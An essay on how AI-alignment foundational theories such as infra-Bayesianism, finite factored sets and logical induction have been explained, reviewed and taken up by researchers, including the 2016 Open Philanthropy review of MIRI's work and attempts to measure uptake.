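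The replies to the advertisement suggest what readers lacked. One mathematician had given up on the posts and was no longer sure the theory was worth the time. Someone else wanted a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages, between the informal summaries and the full sequence, and noted that logical induction had a short version that conveyed the main idea. Others asked for a wiki, a list of questions and answers, or a text consisting only of examples. Another reader had assumed that "inframeasure theory" was an established branch of mathematics, but searched for lectures on it and found none. This reader then realised that the sequence was original research, and guessed that general understanding might take decades, as it had for Pearl's causal graphs.

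The same reader still couldn't say in words what an inframeasure was. Someone answered with a clear summary of why sets of distributions are useful, but when they got to why one can't just update each distribution in the set, they wrote "[reasons i am forgetting]". The coin game demonstrates why, so even someone who could explain the theory to others had not retained the example.

### Exercises and videos

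Three more introductions appeared that spring. AXRP's second interview on the subject, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), covered the basics again before discussing an extension of the theory. In May a writer called Jan published *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, one of the shortest introductions with an estimated reading time of seven minutes, and Thomas Larsen published a longer post on realizability and decision theory. When a reader of Larsen's post apologised in case they had missed something obvious, Larsen answered that the framework is very complicated and that the post aimed only to motivate its basic ideas.

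Appel, meanwhile, thought that people who wanted to prove things with the theory would learn little from the existing posts, because reading can teach only so much. So instead of more prose, Appel wrote a problem sheet, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (2022), which guides readers through inventing the theory's basic mathematics for themselves. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Larsen then polished it, adding definitions, commentary and sketches of proofs.

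The sheet builds up to the theory's central theorem. An a-measure values a list of payoffs by averaging them and adding a constant, so its graph is straight. The lowest of several straight graphs, like the two lines in the randomised coin game, forms a roof shape that never bends upwards. The theorem is that, conversely, any way of valuing payoffs that has this shape and meets a few other conditions is the worst case over some set of a-measures. So a person who starts with abstract conditions on values ends up with worst-case reasoning. One reader posted solutions to most of the sheet and was pleased to find this result at the end. Another published a complete set of solutions on a blog and asked people to find mistakes in them. No other explainer has such clear evidence that its readers could do the mathematics. Appel planned more sheets, but LessWrong lists no second part.

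Parker and Garrod also made a series of videos for people who wanted to know what the theory was and how it might help with alignment. The first four cover background so that viewers don't have to look up terms. The team spent about 400 hours learning the theory and about 320 more writing, filming and editing. If the videos saved 72 viewers ten hours each, they would save as much time as the team spent. One video describes Kosoy's proposal for using the theory to align an AI. She was still changing the proposal, so the team expected parts of the video to be out of date by the time anyone watched it.

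The theory's foundations were changing too. For example, agents maximise reward in early posts and Larsen's explainer, but minimise loss in later ones. By early 2022 Appel thought that much of the sequence could be explained better from scratch, and was writing a "living textbook" to keep up. Some explainers were therefore replacing outdated accounts, not just unclear ones.

### A critical review and a prize

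In February 2023 David Matolcsi, who has a background in pure mathematics, published a long and mostly critical review after working on the theory for three and a half months with Kosoy as his mentor. According to the review, Kosoy estimated that three people in the world fully understood the sequence, and Matolcsi was nowhere near one of them.

Matolcsi complained mainly about how little the theory had solved, rather than its difficulty. After seeing so many formulas, Matolcsi had expected it to solve a large part of the problems it started from, but found mostly definitions, conjectures and groundwork. It seemed to improve on ordinary learning theory when realizability fails, though nobody knew by how much. It did not help with traps, which are actions that do irreversible harm before the agent can learn to avoid them. Matolcsi advised newcomers to spend some time on the problems before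 reading Kosoy's answers.

The harshest criticism was of infra-Bayesian physicalism, the extension in which an agent cares about which computations the universe runs. Its mathematics does not allow any computation to have negative value, so such an agent would create a hell in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy already knew about this problem and considered it serious. Her best answer at the time was that in a finite universe, a hell takes up room that could have gone to something good. Matolcsi also struggled greatly to calculate even the simplest toy example, because the basic objects are distributions and sets nested about five levels deep.

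Most of the discussion that followed concerned Newcomb's problem, which the theory is supposed to handle well. A very reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. The first holds a million dollars if the predictor foresaw the agent taking only that box, and nothing otherwise. The second always holds $1,000. The 2020 sequence adds a fictional rule that the agent gets an infinite reward whenever the prediction is wrong. The worst case is then a correct prediction, which gives the agent a million dollars if it takes only the first box and $1,000 if it takes both. The agent chooses by comparing these worst cases, so it takes only the first box.

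A commenter called this a shell game, arguing that the infinite reward only makes the agent ignore the cases with wrong predictions, which one could cross out by hand. The commenter cited an example from Larsen's explainer in which the boxes are transparent and the method fails.

Kosoy replied that newer versions of the theory don't need the infinite reward, and that the commenter had missed the main point, which is learning. An ordinary learning agent that faces such problems repeatedly may never settle on the best choice, but an infra-Bayesian one provably does, under a condition that excludes the transparent boxes. Kosoy leaned towards accepting that exclusion. With transparent boxes, the best plan can depend on what the agent would do after seeing something its hypothesis rules out, and an agent that sees such a thing should discard the hypothesis. The commenter expected more of a learning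 agent and decided not to study the theory in depth. They disagreed about what a good agent should do, and another explainer probably wouldn't have settled that.

A month after the review, Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, and others added $980. Wentworth suspected that the theory was an ordinary game between an agent and an adversary, written in needlessly abstract notation. For example, the sets are convex (they contain every mixture of their members) because an adversary can choose at random between two strategies.

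No entry did quite what Wentworth had asked. He paid 75% of the money, or $1,110, to Matolcsi for an explanation with almost no mathematics, which he called the best conceptual account he had seen. (On LessWrong the announcement of the prize has 87 points and the winning entry 66.)

That entry's central argument is about an agent that predicts a sequence of digits. The digit is 1 at every position divisible by a square number such as 4 or 9, and 0 elsewhere. An ordinary learning agent considers only sequences that simple machines can produce, and no simple machine produces this one for long. The agent might therefore have a bizarre flaw that makes it guess wrong at every step of this sequence. The flaw would barely affect its performance in the worlds it considers, so its training guarantees don't rule the flaw out.

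An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis "every fourth digit is 1, and Murphy picks the rest". Murphy knows the agent's policy in advance, so the agent can only be sure of getting a quarter of the digits right. If the policy had the flaw, Murphy would produce this sequence to trigger it, and the agent would get less than a quarter right. So a policy that does well under the hypothesis can't have the flaw.

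Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with this, because the agent doesn't have to get the *fourth* digits right, just enough digits somewhere. Kosoy saw nothing wrong with that, since the agent's overall performance is what matters, and a wrong guess in one place might make other digits easier to guess.

They also disagreed about what counts as a result. Matolcsi said that people outside complex analysis took it seriously because it proved things about prime numbers. He saw few comparable successes for infra-Bayesianism apart from Newcomb's problem. Kosoy answered that the original problem was to build a mathematical theory of agents, so theorems about these agents are already progress on it. Her answer is reasonable for someone who accepts her programme, but most readers of explainers are still deciding whether to accept it, and Matolcsi's standard is more useful to them.

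That August a writer called Lorxus published a "redistillation", a 28-page document with new notation, intended for readers who knew some topology and measure theory. The first commenter knew neither subject and could not understand it or the original. Another commenter wrote the short pitch they both wanted, in which an agent might be at least 10% sure of rain and at least 75% sure of no rain, and have no opinion on whether the chance of rain is 15% or 20%. A more elementary companion piece followed in September.

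### An older vocabulary

Kosoy and Appel now advise newcomers not to start with the 2020 sequence, which they say uses obsolete notation. They recommend *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead, which Brittany Gelb published in five parts between May and December 2025. The first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains why an agent can't include every possible environment in its prior. The second teaches ordinary reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, without any infra-Bayesianism. The third repeats those concepts with sets of distributions, the fourth covers decisions made in stages, and the fifth introduces more general objects and applies them to Newcomb's problem and similar problems.

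Gelb's five parts take an estimated 79 minutes to read, about as long as the three main posts of 2020, but they present the ideas in a better order. Readers learn the ordinary version of each idea before the new one, and see nothing beyond sets of distributions until the last part. The examples are also simple. In one, an urn holds 100 red and black balls, at most 25 of them red, and the hypothesis is the set of distributions that give red a probability between 0 and 25%.

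Gelb calls such sets "credal sets", their name in the older literature on imprecise probability. The 2020 sequence had called them "crisp infradistributions", so a reader who knew the older term could easily have missed that the sequence started from a familiar idea.

Kosoy and Appel had missed some of the connections themselves. According to adamShimi, they learned of two important books on imprecise probability only after finishing most of the research. In the discussion of Demski's advertisement, Kosoy also explained that a 1993 economics paper by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler already contained the correct update rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler described beliefs as rankings of actions and didn't use a-measures, but their rule is equivalent. Kosoy therefore thought the main novelty was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, along with what follows for problems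 like Newcomb's. So the move from plain sets to a-measures, which many readers found the hardest part of the theory to get past, solved a problem that economists had solved 27 years earlier in different terms.

Gelb's readers have asked precise questions. One noticed that a space of policies was defined incorrectly and was told "You're absolutely right". Two others asked why an agent that can't assign probabilities to environments should assign them to hypotheses. Kosoy answered that the agent's hypotheses may include a rough description of the truth even if they don't include the exact truth, and that the agent can reasonably give simpler descriptions more weight. These readers were clearly following the definitions, but this doesn't prove that Gelb's version works better, because readers of the 2020 posts had asked good questions too.

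### Who has used the theory?

The main technical papers come from people close to the theory. Kosoy's *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* (2024) is about an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. While working on the problem, Kosoy reported that the agent's total shortfall after $n$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, or as $\log n$ when one option is clearly best. With $\sqrt{n}$ growth, the average shortfall per round after a million rounds is about a tenth of what it was after ten thousand. *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* followed in April 2025. The same month, Marcus Ogren, who later gave Gelb feedback on a draft, posted a version of physicalism that drops the ban on negative values. Kosoy has also pointed out that a 2020 paper on two-player games by Tian and others, which doesn't mention the theory, is in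 effect a result about infra-Bayesian agents.

Other people have occasionally used the theory, in LessWrong posts on causal abstraction, quantum mechanics and haggling. In April 2025, four weeks before Gelb's first part appeared, the AIXI researcher Cole Wyeth described how he had invented a theory of incomplete probabilities and then discovered that it was imprecise probability theory, much as Kosoy had. Little has been written about infra-Bayesianism outside the alignment forums. The *infra-Bayesianism* entry on nLab, a wiki for mathematicians and physicists, is a few sentences long and dates from May 2023.

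Hardly any of this can be traced to someone reading an explainer. The clearest case is the objection about transparent boxes, which the commenter took from Larsen's post, but that was an attempt to refute the theory rather than apply it. The exercises may have helped Viktoria Malyasova, who tested them and supplied solutions before their release in September 2022, and posted research on games in changing populations in March 2023. But Malyasova had been writing about related theorems since April 2022, so the exercises may have made little difference.

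Writing an explainer has led to further contributions more often than reading one has. Larsen wrote one and then improved the exercises. Gelb helped with the 2022 videos and three years later wrote the introduction that Kosoy and Appel now recommend. Both had months of contact with the material and its inventors, as did Matolcsi, who used that time to find out what was wrong with the theory.

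## Who takes these ideas up, and how can uptake be measured?

Finding the few people who have used infra-Bayesianism means going through posts and papers one by one. Counting is quicker, and counts already exist for alignment research texts, researchers, conference places and reader votes. Most of these counts measure how much people write or what they notice, not whether anyone can use a given theory.

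### Texts

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to map alignment research by computer. Kirchner and colleagues thought the field had become opaque, especially to young people trying to enter it, because researchers shared ideas quickly and in many different places. They collected 2,138 posts from the AI Alignment Forum and 707 papers from a preprint server. Software turned each text into a list of numbers reflecting its content and sorted similar texts into five groups.

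The largest group, labelled "alignment foundations", had 988 texts, about 35% of the collection. That made foundational work the biggest part of alignment research in 2022 by number of texts, but three quarters of the collection came from the Forum, where most of this group's texts had appeared, and a short post counted as much as a paper that took a year. A few prolific authors also dominated the group, so the figure shows that a small number of people were publishing a lot of foundational work, but not that anyone else was using it. The figure is also out of date, since MIRI's agent foundations team left in 2024.

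A newer database, described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, has the opposite bias. Anthropic's AI model read and categorised the papers, but the database's creator was still working out how to include forum posts, where theories in agent foundations usually appear first. One commenter suggested grouping the papers by similarity, much as Kirchner and colleagues had done. Another complained that a single category covered several distinct kinds of attack on AI models. A category for foundational work would have the same problem, because someone who has mastered logical induction may know nothing about condensation.

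### People

The 2025 Shallow Review's estimate that one to ten full-time people work on natural abstractions is hard to check, partly because it is unclear whom to count. The *Natural abstractions* entry names four people and lists eight outputs. One of these, a paper on whether different minds and models represent things in similar ways, has 33 authors, more than three times the upper end of the estimate. Most of them presumably don't think of themselves as working on natural abstractions. In an earlier edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the compilers warned that even a list of links is "plenty subjective". They had put each piece of work in a single cluster, although much of it could have gone in several.

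Iliad planned about 35 places for the 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon. It set that number before the application deadline, so the figure doesn't measure how many people wanted to come or how many came. The announced topics were decision theory, learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction, and bounded optimality, which concerns how well an agent can do with limited computing power. Of the four theories introduced earlier, only logical induction is listed by name, though the other three fit under broader topics.

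These figures are rough, but they help put the number of users in proportion. Six people wrote the factored space paper, which extends finite factored sets and which the Shallow Review also lists under natural abstractions. Six users would be a sign of failure in machine learning, but six is a lot in a specialty with at most ten full-time researchers, even if some of the six work mainly on other things. A theory in agent foundations may have few users simply because few people could use it.

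### Votes, comments and links

Votes on posts about finite factored sets show how much a count depends on who is voting. In a July 2026 copy of LessWrong's page on the theory, Wache's explainer, *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (2022), has 189 points and Garrabrant's original talk has 157. Another copy gives 174 and 148, so a score means little without a date. On the AI Alignment Forum, which counts only its members' votes, the two had nearly the same score in May 2026, with 56 points for the explainer and 54 for the talk.

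The comments differ far more. The Forum shows 70 of the talk's 97 comments but only two of the explainer's 35. One announces that the moderators have "curated" the explainer (featured it for more readers), and the other explains who the moderator is. So most of the discussion among Forum members was about the talk. This doesn't necessarily reflect badly on the explainer, since Garrabrant was there to answer questions about the talk, his answers count as comments, and readers who understand an explainer have less to ask.

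The moderator's comment is better evidence of understanding than all the votes, because it shows which parts of the post the moderator understood well. The pictures led the moderator to imagine a factored set as a box, with one dimension for each factor. If a property depends only on colour and shape, the objects that have it form a block that runs the full length of the box in every other direction. The moderator also liked the exercises, but found the pictures less helpful towards the end and came away with a weaker grasp of causal inference.

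Links have a similar weakness. One forum summary that linked to Wache's explainer suggested that factored sets might make future AI systems easier to interpret, and a commenter objected that the theory isn't about interpretability. That link would still count as evidence of uptake. Page views are even weaker evidence, because they include readers who leave at the first definition.

Citations take more effort than votes, but an author can cite a theory in a list of related work without being able to calculate anything with it. Authors can also use an idea without citing it, as Tian and others did when they proved what is in effect a result about infra-Bayesian agents. A citation count for Garrabrant's 2021 paper would also include work that Garrabrant helped to write, which is not uptake by other people.

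### From a talk to a theorem

Another way to measure uptake is to follow one theory and look at what people did with it. Finite factored sets are a good case because the record extends from the first talk to a general theorem.

Demand for an explainer appeared almost immediately. *Finite Factored Sets: LW transcript with running commentary* (Bensinger and Garrabrant, 2021) includes notes the audience typed during the talk. In one, Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, wrote that he had liked it when causality came from pictures he could look at, and asked, "Does finite factored sets have pictures?" In July 2021 he posted two small worked examples of his own. Kehrenberg's *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* followed in March 2022, with a warning that its cases made no use of the theory's "more exciting properties".

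Magdalena Wache's pictures appeared in December 2022, a year and a half after Filan's question, and did cover one of those properties. Wache ends with an experiment that produces two bits, with these probabilities:

| First bit | Second bit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 9% |

The two bits are related. The first is 0 in 10% of all cases, but in only about 1% of the cases where the second is 0. Someone using Pearl's method on these two variables can't tell whether the first bit causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both.

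Wache then considers a third variable, whether the two bits differ. They differ 90% of the time whether the first bit is 0 (9 out of 10) or 1 (81 out of 90), so this variable is independent of the first bit. We can describe the data as two independent steps. The first bit is 1 with probability 90%, and a separate random event, also with probability 90%, makes the second bit the opposite of the first. In the theory's terms, the first bit depends on one factor and the second depends on both, so the first bit comes before the second.

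The same explanation fails if the second bit came first. The first bit would then have to differ from the second 50% of the time when the second is 1 and nearly 99% of the time when it is 0, so the flip would no longer be independent of the bit it acts on.

Many people doubted that anyone could infer a cause this way, so Wache also derived the result in Pearl's framework. With the third variable included, four causal graphs fit the data. Because the third variable is an exact function of the two bits, Wache can show that three of these graphs reduce to the fourth, in which the first bit causes the second. Pearl's framework thus gives the same answer, but only if the researcher thinks to include the third variable, whereas factored sets require the researcher to consider every such variable.

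The inference requires the independence to be exact and not a numerical coincidence. If the probabilities were 2%, 9%, 80% and 9%, the bits would differ about 82% of the time when the first bit is 0 and 90% of the time when it is 1, so the argument would fail. Anyone applying the method to real measurements would have to decide how much deviation from independence to accept.

A month later, David Reber tried to take the example further in *Using finite factored sets for causal representation learning* (2023). Reber referred to the model at the end of Wache's post and picked out its main lesson, that Pearl's graphs require a separate argument about exact functions. Reber wanted to know whether an algorithm based on factored sets could learn objects and physics from a video, or find the concepts inside a language model. This is direct evidence that a reader went from the explainer to a problem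 of their own.

Reber understood the example, but the reply shows that he could not go ahead because the algorithm he needed did not exist yet. The person who answered was still writing up a proof about whether a computer can always settle these questions of order in the finite case, and planned to work on efficiency next. They had also nearly finished extending the theory to infinite sets. Garrabrant had named both problems as directions for future work in 2021.

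The person who replied was probably Matthias Mayer, whose later posts match these plans. Infinite sets matter because many ordinary quantities, such as a temperature, can take infinitely many values. Appel had covered one kind of infinite case in September 2021. Between July and November 2023, Mayer posted a reformulation of the theory, a counterexample, a definition of history for the infinite setting, and a proof there of the main theorem, which links separate factors to statistical independence. (The history of a variable is the set of factors it depends on.)

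Two papers followed in the first days of December 2024. Garrabrant, Mayer, Wache, Leon Lang, Eisenstat and Holger Dell wrote the factored space paper. Wache had thanked Garrabrant and Lang for feedback on the explainer two years earlier. The other paper gives the general theory of structural independence, which Mayer presented to forum readers seven months later in *A theory of structural independence*.

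A dice game shows what "structural" independence means. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two dice Ann rolls, and Ben rolls the other. Both results depend on the coin and both dice. If one die always lands on six and the other always on one, Ann's result reveals Ben's. If both dice are fair, the results are independent, but this independence is numerical rather than structural, because it holds only when the dice happen to have the same probabilities.

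Suppose we know how the coin landed. After heads, Ann's result depends only on the first die and Ben's only on the second. After tails, it is the other way round. They never depend on the same die, so their results are structurally independent *given the coin*, however the dice are loaded. Because the coin determines which die matters to Ann, the general theory allows a variable's history to be random too.

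By this point, Garrabrant's "finite factored sets" had become "factored spaces", "factored space models" and "structural independence", and the person who answered Reber had considered the name "Logical Time Theory". A count of mentions of the original name will therefore miss some of the most advanced work on the theory.

### Sorting the posts by grade

The July 2026 copy of LessWrong's page for the theory lists 29 posts. Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote ten of them, and twelve other people wrote the remaining 19. The table sorts these 19 by the highest grade of use that the title, summary or discussion indicates, and by whether they were published before or after Wache's explainer.

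| Grade | Before the explainer | After the explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Stating | Newsletter summary, AXRP interview, two short questions | – |
| Computing | Filan's two examples, Kehrenberg's toy examples | – |
| Applying | – | Reber's question (an attempt) |
| Extending or refuting | Appel on infinite sets | Five posts by Mayer, two by J Bostock |
| Mainly about something else | – | A compilation on boundaries in AI safety, an essay called *Pythia* |

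The explainer is the nineteenth post and belongs under computing. Some of the other classifications are debatable. Bostock's posts translate factored sets into Bayes nets, the graphs that Pearl's method uses, and a stricter reader might classify that as computing. Counting the interview as stating is generous, since Garrabrant does most of the explaining.

Surprisingly, eight posts extend the theory, but only one tries to apply it to an outside problem, and that post is a question. At least in this field, people don't seem to move from reading to computing to applying to extending in that order. A mathematician can generalise a theorem without having a practical use for it, and someone with a practical problem may have to wait for that generalisation.

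The votes differ greatly from the grades. Reber's question has two points, the lowest score on the page. The eight posts that extend the theory have 15 comments between them, compared with 97 for the original talk. *Pythia*, which is mainly about something else, has 100 points, more than any of the 19 posts except the explainer.

Counting people rather than posts also changes the result, because only three people wrote the eight posts that extend the theory, and Mayer wrote five of them. The page is incomplete too, since it depends on someone labelling each post. It has no separate entry for the factored space paper, perhaps the most important work to build on the theory.

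The same list gives a crude comparison of use before and after an explainer. In the 19 months between the talk and Wache's post, other people published eight posts, or about five a year. In the three and a half years after Wache's post, they published ten, or fewer than three a year, so by that measure interest fell by almost half. But the number of posts that extended the theory rose from one to seven, which makes the explainer look like a great success.

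Neither comparison is convincing. A new theory attracts summaries and questions whether or not anyone explains it well, and these become rarer once it is familiar. If Mayer answered Reber, he had nearly finished much of the extension within weeks or months of the explainer's publication, so he had probably started before it came out. To separate the explainer's influence from these other causes, someone would have to ask Mayer, Bostock and Reber what they had read and when, which would take an afternoon. A future explainer could also invite readers to post their solutions, as some readers of the infra-Bayesian problem sheet did, to provide a record of what they could calculate.

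## Is poor understanding what holds these ideas back?

Asking Mayer, Bostock and Reber what they had read would show how an explainer reached them, but not why so few other people took up finite factored sets. One possible answer is the comprehension bottleneck, the claim that people make little use of an idea mainly because too few of them understand it. There are at least four other explanations, and each would leave different traces:

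| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too few people understand the ideas | Critics describe the work wrongly and warm to it once someone explains it |
| Readers doubt that the ideas matter for AI | Critics describe the work accurately and still don't want it |
| The payoff from learning them is too uncertain | Readers stop early, and return when someone they trust vouches for the theory |
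| The results are not yet strong | Experts find the theorems easy, and a stronger theorem gets attention even if it is hard to read |
| Attention has moved to language models | Interest drops in the 2020s, and earlier readers were keener |

Several of these can be true at once, and the mix may differ between theories. For example, the readers who gave up on infra-Bayesianism fit the first and third rows.

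### Twelve reviewers and five results

The best outside evidence comes from a funding decision. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker interested in AI risk, was deciding how much to give MIRI and found its research unusually hard to judge. It asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five, all from the agent foundations agenda:

- a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar on making a theorem-proving program reason about proofs like its own
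- an unfinished draft by Kosoy, later the co-creator of infra-Bayesianism, on "optimal predictors"
- a paper on "inductive coherence", a way to give mathematical statements probabilities that respect the logical relations between them
- a paper on predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after ever longer delays
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

The twelve reviewers were four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who cared a great deal about explanation and published *Research Debt* the following year. Two advisers and one or two outsiders read each written paper. MIRI wanted logical induction kept confidential, so no outsider saw it, but Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk,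 heard a presentation of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It judged the combined output roughly equal to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years and recommended $500,000 instead, despite "strong reservations". Its reasons included doubt about its own verdict, MIRI's early work on describing the alignment problem, and the many hours MIRI's staff had given to the review. The grant is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone had found a use for the theorems.

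Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes nine reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers. The advisers judged the papers' relevance to AI safety.

| Paper | How hard the work was | How clear the paper was | Relevance to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | About 20 people in the world could start such a project at once | "exceptionally well-written" | One adviser: about as promising as other safety research. Another: less |
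| Inductive coherence | Correct, but the properties it proves are fairly straightforward | Mostly good, though one reviewer wanted a clearer abstract | Average or below |
| Delayed answers | A day or two for a good graduate student, or a couple of weeks for an expert | Mixed, with gaps in the proofs | Average or below |

The best-written paper did not win the reviewers over, which suggests that poor writing was not the main problem. It dealt with a program that must prove a new version of itself is safe before installing it. Gödel showed that a powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program can't fully verify a successor that uses the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar built a series of weaker guarantees, in which a program with ten levels of trust can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight. One adviser called this the most impressive MIRI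 work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems.

Before the external review, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, sent Open Philanthropy written forecasts. He gave the theorem-prover paper a 10% chance of a good review and thought most readers would not understand it. But the outside reviewer understood it well enough that Soares agreed with their account of what it had and had not achieved.

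### Objections that better writing could meet

Some of the criticism did come from what the papers left out. A reviewer of the inductive coherence paper wanted "concrete natural examples" in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and older methods do not. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that the lack of them was a weakness and offered one. The usual axioms of arithmetic form an infinite list. If a method treats them as independent and gives each a 90% chance of being true, it gives the first hundred together a chance of about 0.003%, and the whole list a chance of zero. The method then can't reason on the assumption that arithmetic is true. Inductive coherence avoids this, and the paper could easily have included a paragraph saying so.

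A reviewer of the paper on delays asked why MIRI had not used a standard method, which keeps a set of forecasters and gives more weight to those that have done well. Soares replied that the paper contained an example built to make that method fail. Suppose outcomes come in runs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. A single coin toss decides every outcome in a run, and nobody sees any of them until the run ends. After a run of 100 heads, the forecaster that always predicts heads has been right at least 100 times out of 111, so the standard method gives it a lot of weight. But a new toss decides the next 1,000 outcomes, so the right forecast is still 50%. The reviewer missed the purpose of this example despite having read the paper closely enough to find mistakes in the proofs.

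Soares also conceded that the proofs were "a bit lax" and the notation more unusual than it needed to be. MIRI posted corrections.

The most serious gap was that neither paper on probabilities explained why anyone should want its method. Soares didn't think either was compelling alone. One method respected logical relations, the other picked up statistical patterns, and the simple ways of doing each were incompatible. MIRI cared about that conflict, which a reader of only one of the papers could not have seen. One adviser who reviewed the paper on delays had to "speculate" about why MIRI was working on the subject.

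In the discussion under MIRI's fundraising appeal that autumn, Soares accepted that MIRI had to get better at explaining how it chose its problems. Partway through the review, Dewey had written down his understanding so far, and Soares found many places where it differed from what Soares thought he had conveyed. Soares blamed himself for not checking sooner. He had also tried to answer questions about which specific disaster solving each problem would prevent, when he should have said that MIRI mostly didn't choose problems that way. He named technical writing as one of MIRI's main bottlenecks.

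### Objections that it could not

Clearer writing would not have resolved other objections. One is that the inductive coherence algorithm takes doubly exponential time. If its *n*th estimate takes $2^{2^n}$ steps, the fifth takes about 4.3 billion and the tenth more than $10^{308}$. Soares answered that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms, and that earlier ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all, so any algorithm was progress. A reader can understand that answer and still want a practical algorithm.

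The guarantees also describe only what happens eventually. An adviser pointed out that a system could satisfy them and still be certain today of something it had not proved, as long as it would eventually correct itself. For safety, the adviser wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now.

Soares argued that a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable ideal will probably not work well either, so the ideal matters even if no machine follows it exactly. He traced most of the remaining disagreement to his beliefs that advanced AI would be very hard to align without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI arrived first. Open Philanthropy's advisers were less convinced of both, and a clearer proof about coin runs has no bearing on either.

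Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had warned before the reviews against looking for difficulty. He expected the ideas that would eventually make AI safe to have simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, that reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He may be right, but trivial results look easy too, so reviewers still need another way to tell important ideas from trivial ones.

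MIRI's forecasts don't settle the matter either. Soares gave the inductive coherence paper a 60% chance of a "meh" from outsiders and a 20% chance of a "good". Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI expected lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made real progress. If so, lukewarm reviews are equally weak evidence of poor work and of misunderstanding by the reviewers.

The sample may also have made MIRI look worse than it was. Open Philanthropy wanted work by newer staff and left out the one paper that MIRI had written for academic readers. Soares said afterwards that the two probability papers had been a poor choice for external review, and that the proof in one had taken less than a week.

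There is some evidence that poor understanding does hold these ideas back. Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, which Open Philanthropy thought might reflect a deeper understanding. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, and people who like a research programme tend to spend longer on it.

A critic in the same discussion found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, because two of the people involved had worked with MIRI and one had spent 100 hours on it. The critic wrote that if MIRI couldn't convince them, blaming misunderstanding made it sound "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". The critic later lost a $1,000 even-odds bet with Carl Shulman that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable.

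### What logical induction requires

The next review was more favourable, largely because of logical induction. Logical induction requires a reasoner to set prices that no efficient trader with limited risk can exploit for unlimited profit.

Suppose a program will print either 0 or 1, and nobody has run it yet. Shares in "it prints 0" trade at 60 cents and shares in "it prints 1" at 55 cents, and a share pays a dollar if its statement is true. A trader who sells one of each collects $1.15, pays out $1 whatever the program prints, and keeps 15 cents. If a new program like this comes along every day and the prices stay the same, the trader's profit grows without limit and without risk. The rule forbids this, so the two prices must eventually add up to about a dollar, even for programs that nobody will run for years.

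Now suppose the market keeps charging 15 cents for claims that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. A trader who sells these shares keeps 15 cents about nine times in ten and loses 85 cents the rest of the time, for an average gain of 5 cents. The trader has to wait for each bet to settle before making the next, or the possible losses would have no limit. But the profit grows forever, so the price has to move towards 10 cents. Someone who could work out the digits in time would earn much more, but the rule covers only strategies that a computer can carry out quickly.

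The program example is about logical relations, and the pi example is about statistical patterns. These were the subjects of the two papers that had not impressed reviewers, and a single rule now covered both. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, the inductive coherence paper was still being written in December 2015, so the single rule followed within months.

The early abridged version by Garrabrant and colleagues has a stranger example, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents the sentence is true and a share is worth a dollar, so everyone should buy. At 60 cents it is false and a share is worth nothing, so everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with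 the price. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then trade nothing at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

The rule sets no deadline, which is the weakness the advisers had complained about. A market could misprice the first million programs by 15 cents each, lose $150,000 to the trader, and still satisfy the rule. In the full paper, Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast it converges.

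### A long paper with a short idea

The full paper runs to more than 125 pages, but few people needed to read it to understand the main idea. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), suggested starting with the abridged version. Andrew Critch, who wrote the paper with Garrabrant and three others, explained it in a 2016 talk at EA Global in San Francisco. Two days after the announcement, the stock-market speculator who writes the Bayesian Investor Blog found the paper difficult for non-mathematicians and recommended a video instead, but correctly reported that the method uses prediction markets. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduced it to readers of a mathematics blog the following week, though Yuan had been an intern at MIRI, so this interest was not entirely independent. Xu, in *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction*, later summarised the main arguments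 for readers with little mathematical training.

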